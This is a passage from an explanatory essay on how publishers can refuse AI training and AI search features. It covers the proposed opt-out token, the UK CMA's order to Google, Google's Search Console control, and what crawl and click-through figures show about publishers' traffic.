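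Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* argues for reversing the default, so that AI companies would need explicit consent before they train on a work. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for the licensing of training data, argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) that few rights holders use opt-outs because many don't know they exist and others have more pressing work. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in a survey of 203 professional artists, 59% of whom had never heard of robots.txt, as longform.social reports.

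The best reply is that the token is easier for publishers to use than the existing system. Two lines are easier to explain to an artist than a list of crawlers, and the makers of publishing software could turn them into a single switch. They could even turn the refusal on by default, which would protect owners who never open their settings. AI companies might then doubt that the refusal expressed the owner's wishes, but they could hardly object on those grounds while treating the absence of a refusal as the owner's choice.

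This reply doesn't apply to people without their own website. An illustrator who sells through an online marketplace still depends on the marketplace to add the token.

### A refusal brings no payment

NetNewsLedger's *Major AI companies back one website signal for rejecting model training* (2026) notes that the token does not settle disputes over compensation. An AI company that honours a refusal owes the newspaper nothing and trains on other material instead.

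How much leverage a newspaper gains by opting out depends on how easily an AI company can replace its articles. If the newspaper has 200,000 articles and the company has a billion other documents, the company probably loses little by leaving the articles out. It may also find the same facts, such as hospital waiting times, on other sites. A publisher has more leverage if nobody else has its archive, or if it refuses together with a large group of other publishers.

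Digiday's *Google's forced AI opt out* reports that Google has said it will never pay for training, so refusing is unlikely to lead to a training licence from Google. Publishers may have more leverage over grounding, for which Google has not ruled out payment. Rijo reports that Google plans to apply the token to grounding in Gemini as well, so a newspaper that refuses training will also withhold something Google might pay for. That is an unintended benefit of a rule that stops publishers from refusing training while allowing grounding.

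Opting out also doesn't get publishers paid for content that companies have already used for training. The token doesn't cover that content, and Jason Kint, who heads the trade body Digital Content Next, complained that the UK's new rules for Google don't either.

### Live answers matter more to income

Publishers' main commercial worry is that readers will get what they need from an AI answer and never visit the site. Cooper writes that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, and Abu-Fadel notes that live retrieval has become an important part of some licensing deals. Nate Hake, who owns a travel website, complained to the IETF's working group about AI use before the token appeared.

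Google told the UK's competition regulator that training does not harm publishers, because a model that relies only on its training soon goes out of date and cannot replace their pages. Publishers deny that training is harmless. But if Google is right that such a model is a poor substitute for news, opting out of training protects little of a newspaper's traffic, and the greater threat is AI answers that draw on current articles.

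There is good evidence that such answers reduce visits. TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks* describes a randomised experiment on more than 1,000 participants in the United States, run by researchers at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks to outside websites from ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and users were no more satisfied. Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of searches with and without an AI Overview, because those searches may differ in other ways. For instance, Google tends to answer simple questions itself.

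The effect of AI Overviews on clicks may be changing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive on how often people click an ordinary result when an AI Overview is present. The rate rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, but was still below the 3.2% recorded in January 2025.

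A publisher can still have good reason to refuse training first, because training is the harder use to reverse. Training may also matter more for material that ages slowly, such as recipes or explanations of medical terms, which a model can reproduce fairly well without looking anything up.

### What the crawl and referral figures count

Publishers often compare how much AI companies take from their sites with how many readers they send back. The figures in circulation count different things:

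| Figure | Who measured it | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 billion in 30 days | ScalePost | Requests by the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties |
| 0.15% | ScalePost | The share of those requests that were for robots.txt |
| "Billions" a week | Google | Clicks from AI features in Google Search to all websites |
| 800 million | People Inc. | Visits from Google that this large publisher lost between early 2024 and early 2026 |

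The 0.15% does not measure the share of crawls that lead to a visit, or anything else about readers. ScalePost's billion requests average up to about 670,000 a day per property. That gives some idea of the load on publishers' servers, but Abu-Fadel does not give the corresponding number of visits or break the requests down by purpose.

Google's figure counts clicks across the whole web but not crawling, so nobody can combine it with ScalePost's figure to get a ratio. People Inc.'s loss is large, but AI answers may not have caused all of it, since Google also changes its ranking and readers change their habits.

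A newspaper can use its server logs to calculate how many crawler requests it receives for each reader the four companies send. If their crawlers make 600,000 requests in a day and their services send 300 readers, the ratio is 2,000 to one. That would support a complaint about server costs, but it's a poor guide to what the articles are worth. A company may fetch a page ten times and never use it in an answer, or fetch it once and use it in thousands. The opt-out token would not improve the ratio, because a company can honour it and keep crawling.

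### The missing search preference

Cooper's main criticism is that Kelley's draft has no equivalent token for search, even though the two companies that make up nearly all of the search market support it. Cooper argues that Google and Microsoft could have sent a powerful message by making "search: yes; AI training: no" simple to declare. The working group's definition of search was already mostly agreed. With a second token, which does not exist, the newspaper might write:

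```
User-Agent: __usage_search
Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

These extra lines would change little today, since Google and Microsoft already list pages that their crawlers may fetch. A search preference would still be useful because its definition covers links and excerpts but not generated summaries, so a newspaper that allowed search would be telling Google what it was agreeing to. At present a newspaper can only let Googlebot visit, and Google decides which features count as search.

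Even so, the second token would not keep the hospital article out of AI Overviews. Allowing search leaves the newspaper's preference about AI use unknown, so it would need a third token to refuse that use. The working group is still arguing about the AI use category, which may be why Kelley left it out. That doesn't explain as well why search is missing.

The omission strengthens another objection from Springer, who called the companies' joint support for an unfinished draft "the antithesis" of the standards process. In the working group, publishers can push for preferences about search and AI use as well as training. The four companies acted on their own, so they could pick the one preference that affects their products least. They are advancing the token faster than the group could, but publishers had no say in what it covers.

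### Google's crawler and the UK's requirements

A newspaper that objects to OpenAI can block GPTBot without losing search traffic. It can't do the same with Google, because blocking Googlebot would also remove it from Google's search results. Publishers therefore want Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, which the opt-out token does not require.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has dealt with part of this problem. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. According to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, the order also requires Google to:

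- extend the opt-out to AI Mode and to Discover, its feed of suggested articles on phones;
- credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results;
- let sites keep their data out of fine-tuning;
- report regularly on its compliance.

Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make the changes. The order is binding in Britain, unlike the token. When the CMA first proposed the rules, Owen Meredith, head of the News Media Association, a British trade body, said penalties could reach 10% of Google's worldwide turnover. If Google used the token to meet the requirement on fine-tuning, a British publisher could report it to the regulator for failing to honour the token.

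Meredith would still have preferred separate crawlers. Under the CMA's approach, Google collects the hospital article once and then has to keep it out of its AI features internally, where the newspaper cannot check. If Google used a separate AI crawler, the newspaper could block it and check its own logs. Bannister believes that Google could make the split almost immediately, and that it avoids doing so because the single crawler gives it an advantage over OpenAI. Google says new controls might make search fragmented or confusing for users, which is a fair concern about the results page but a weak argument against a second crawler.

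The CMA also put off, for at least 12 months from its original proposal, a rule that would make Google negotiate fair payment. A spokesperson later told Digiday that the June order strengthens publishers' bargaining power and that the CMA could bring forward further measures on "a fair exchange of value". The opt-out lets publishers withhold their work from AI training, but it helps them in a negotiation only if they can afford to use it.

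### The Search Console control

Google responded to the CMA with a setting in Search Console. Google began testing it with some British sites in June, according to the company's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that Google released it to all sites worldwide at the end of August. The American trade body News/Media Alliance said it was "cautiously optimistic" when Google first said it would explore such an option.

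Google's AI features in Search include sites by default. If a newspaper excludes itself, these features stop linking to its articles and using them as input for answers, usually within a few days. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* says this does not affect ranking elsewhere in Search. An owner can also apply the setting to a single folder, such as `/health/`.

Bannister called the control "nonsensical" and cosmetic, saying publishers wanted to stop Google's AI from drawing on their pages, not just to choose where its answers appear. This criticism seems too strong because, according to the help page, these features do not use excluded pages to generate answers. Bannister is right that the control does not affect training. To opt out of training, a site needs Google-Extended or, from 2027, the token.

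The help page gives publishers a better objection, because it warns that content from other sites will still appear and may resemble theirs. If the newspaper excludes its investigation into waiting times, someone who searches for the hospital may still see an AI Overview based on a rival's summary of it. The newspaper would lose its link, and the reader would still have an answer. The experiment that found 39.8% fewer clicks compared searches with and without AI Overviews, so it doesn't show what one publisher would gain by leaving them. The gain would be much larger if every outlet that covered the hospital left at once, but each outlet does better if the others leave first.

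Chris Dicker, who runs Candr Media Group, objects in Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* that the control covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, so a publisher cannot leave one and stay in the other. He also fears that Google might later add all of Discover to the control, which would affect the many publishers that rely on Discover for traffic.

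### What publishers can learn from the new click data

In June, publishers' most common complaint was that they could not judge what they would lose by opting out. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), the first reports showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, which pages appeared, and in which countries, on which devices and when. They did not include clicks. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said that with enough data "we could make that decision very quickly". Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet expected many publishers to stay in because they feared the unknown.

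That complaint is now partly out of date. On 1 December Google began to show sites how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google also said that, for half of the sites that appear in these features daily, a larger share of appearances leads to a click there than in Search overall, according to Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

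The first independent checks were less favourable. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that the combined click-through rate for ten sites in Google's AI features was less than half their rate in web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that sites in another small sample appeared in AI features more often than before, but that click-through rates fell for most of them. Google could still be right, because its claim allows for half of all sites to do worse, and one large site can outweigh nine small ones in a combined rate.

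Wilson-Beales warns that the clicks in the report are only the traffic a site puts at risk by opting out. Some of those readers would still arrive through ordinary results. The reports also can't show how many readers the AI answers kept away. A site that opts out might also lose its place among the news headlines that Google sometimes puts inside an AI Overview, though Google has not confirmed this.

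The newspaper can get a better estimate by experiment. Suppose its health section receives 40,000 visits a month from Google, 4,000 of them through AI features. The newspaper opts the health folder out for a month and leaves its education section alone. If health falls to 37,000 visits while education stays level, opting out reduced visits by about 3,000, and around 1,000 of the readers who would have come through AI features came another way. One month is too short to be sure, since a big health story could hide the loss. But a publisher can now test the control on part of its site before applying it to the rest.

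### Whether low use would prove satisfaction

Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media Group, expects hardly anyone to use the Search Console control and fears that Google will present this as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. AI companies could make the same argument about the token if few sites adopt it.

In Google's case the argument is weak. A publisher can dislike AI Overviews and still stay in them because leaving would give its place to a rival. A site whose owner has never opened the setting also counts as included. Forrest argues that if Google had to ask for permission, it would have to show publishers why they should agree. Will Hayter of the CMA thinks people make too much of the difference between opting in and opting out, and says Google could comply with either. But the default matters a good deal when many owners never make a decision.

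Publishers' use of other controls also suggests that what they think they could lose by refusing affects how many refuse. IPTC found that fewer publishers block Google-Extended than GPTBot, although blocking either one refuses training. Some may not know that blocking Google-Extended doesn't affect Google Search, or may not want to risk it. Digiday reports that other publishers have worked out what would happen if they left Google's search results entirely, which suggests they are dissatisfied.

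Low use of the token would be somewhat more informative, because refusing training doesn't put search traffic at risk. It would mean little in 2026, before Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun to honour the token, or among artists who have never heard of robots.txt. But suppose that in 2028 all four companies honour it and most large news publishers, which have lawyers and web teams, still haven't added it. Some would have signed licences, and some would want to stay in Gemini's answers. Indifference to training would be a reasonable explanation for the rest, though they might still object to AI answers.
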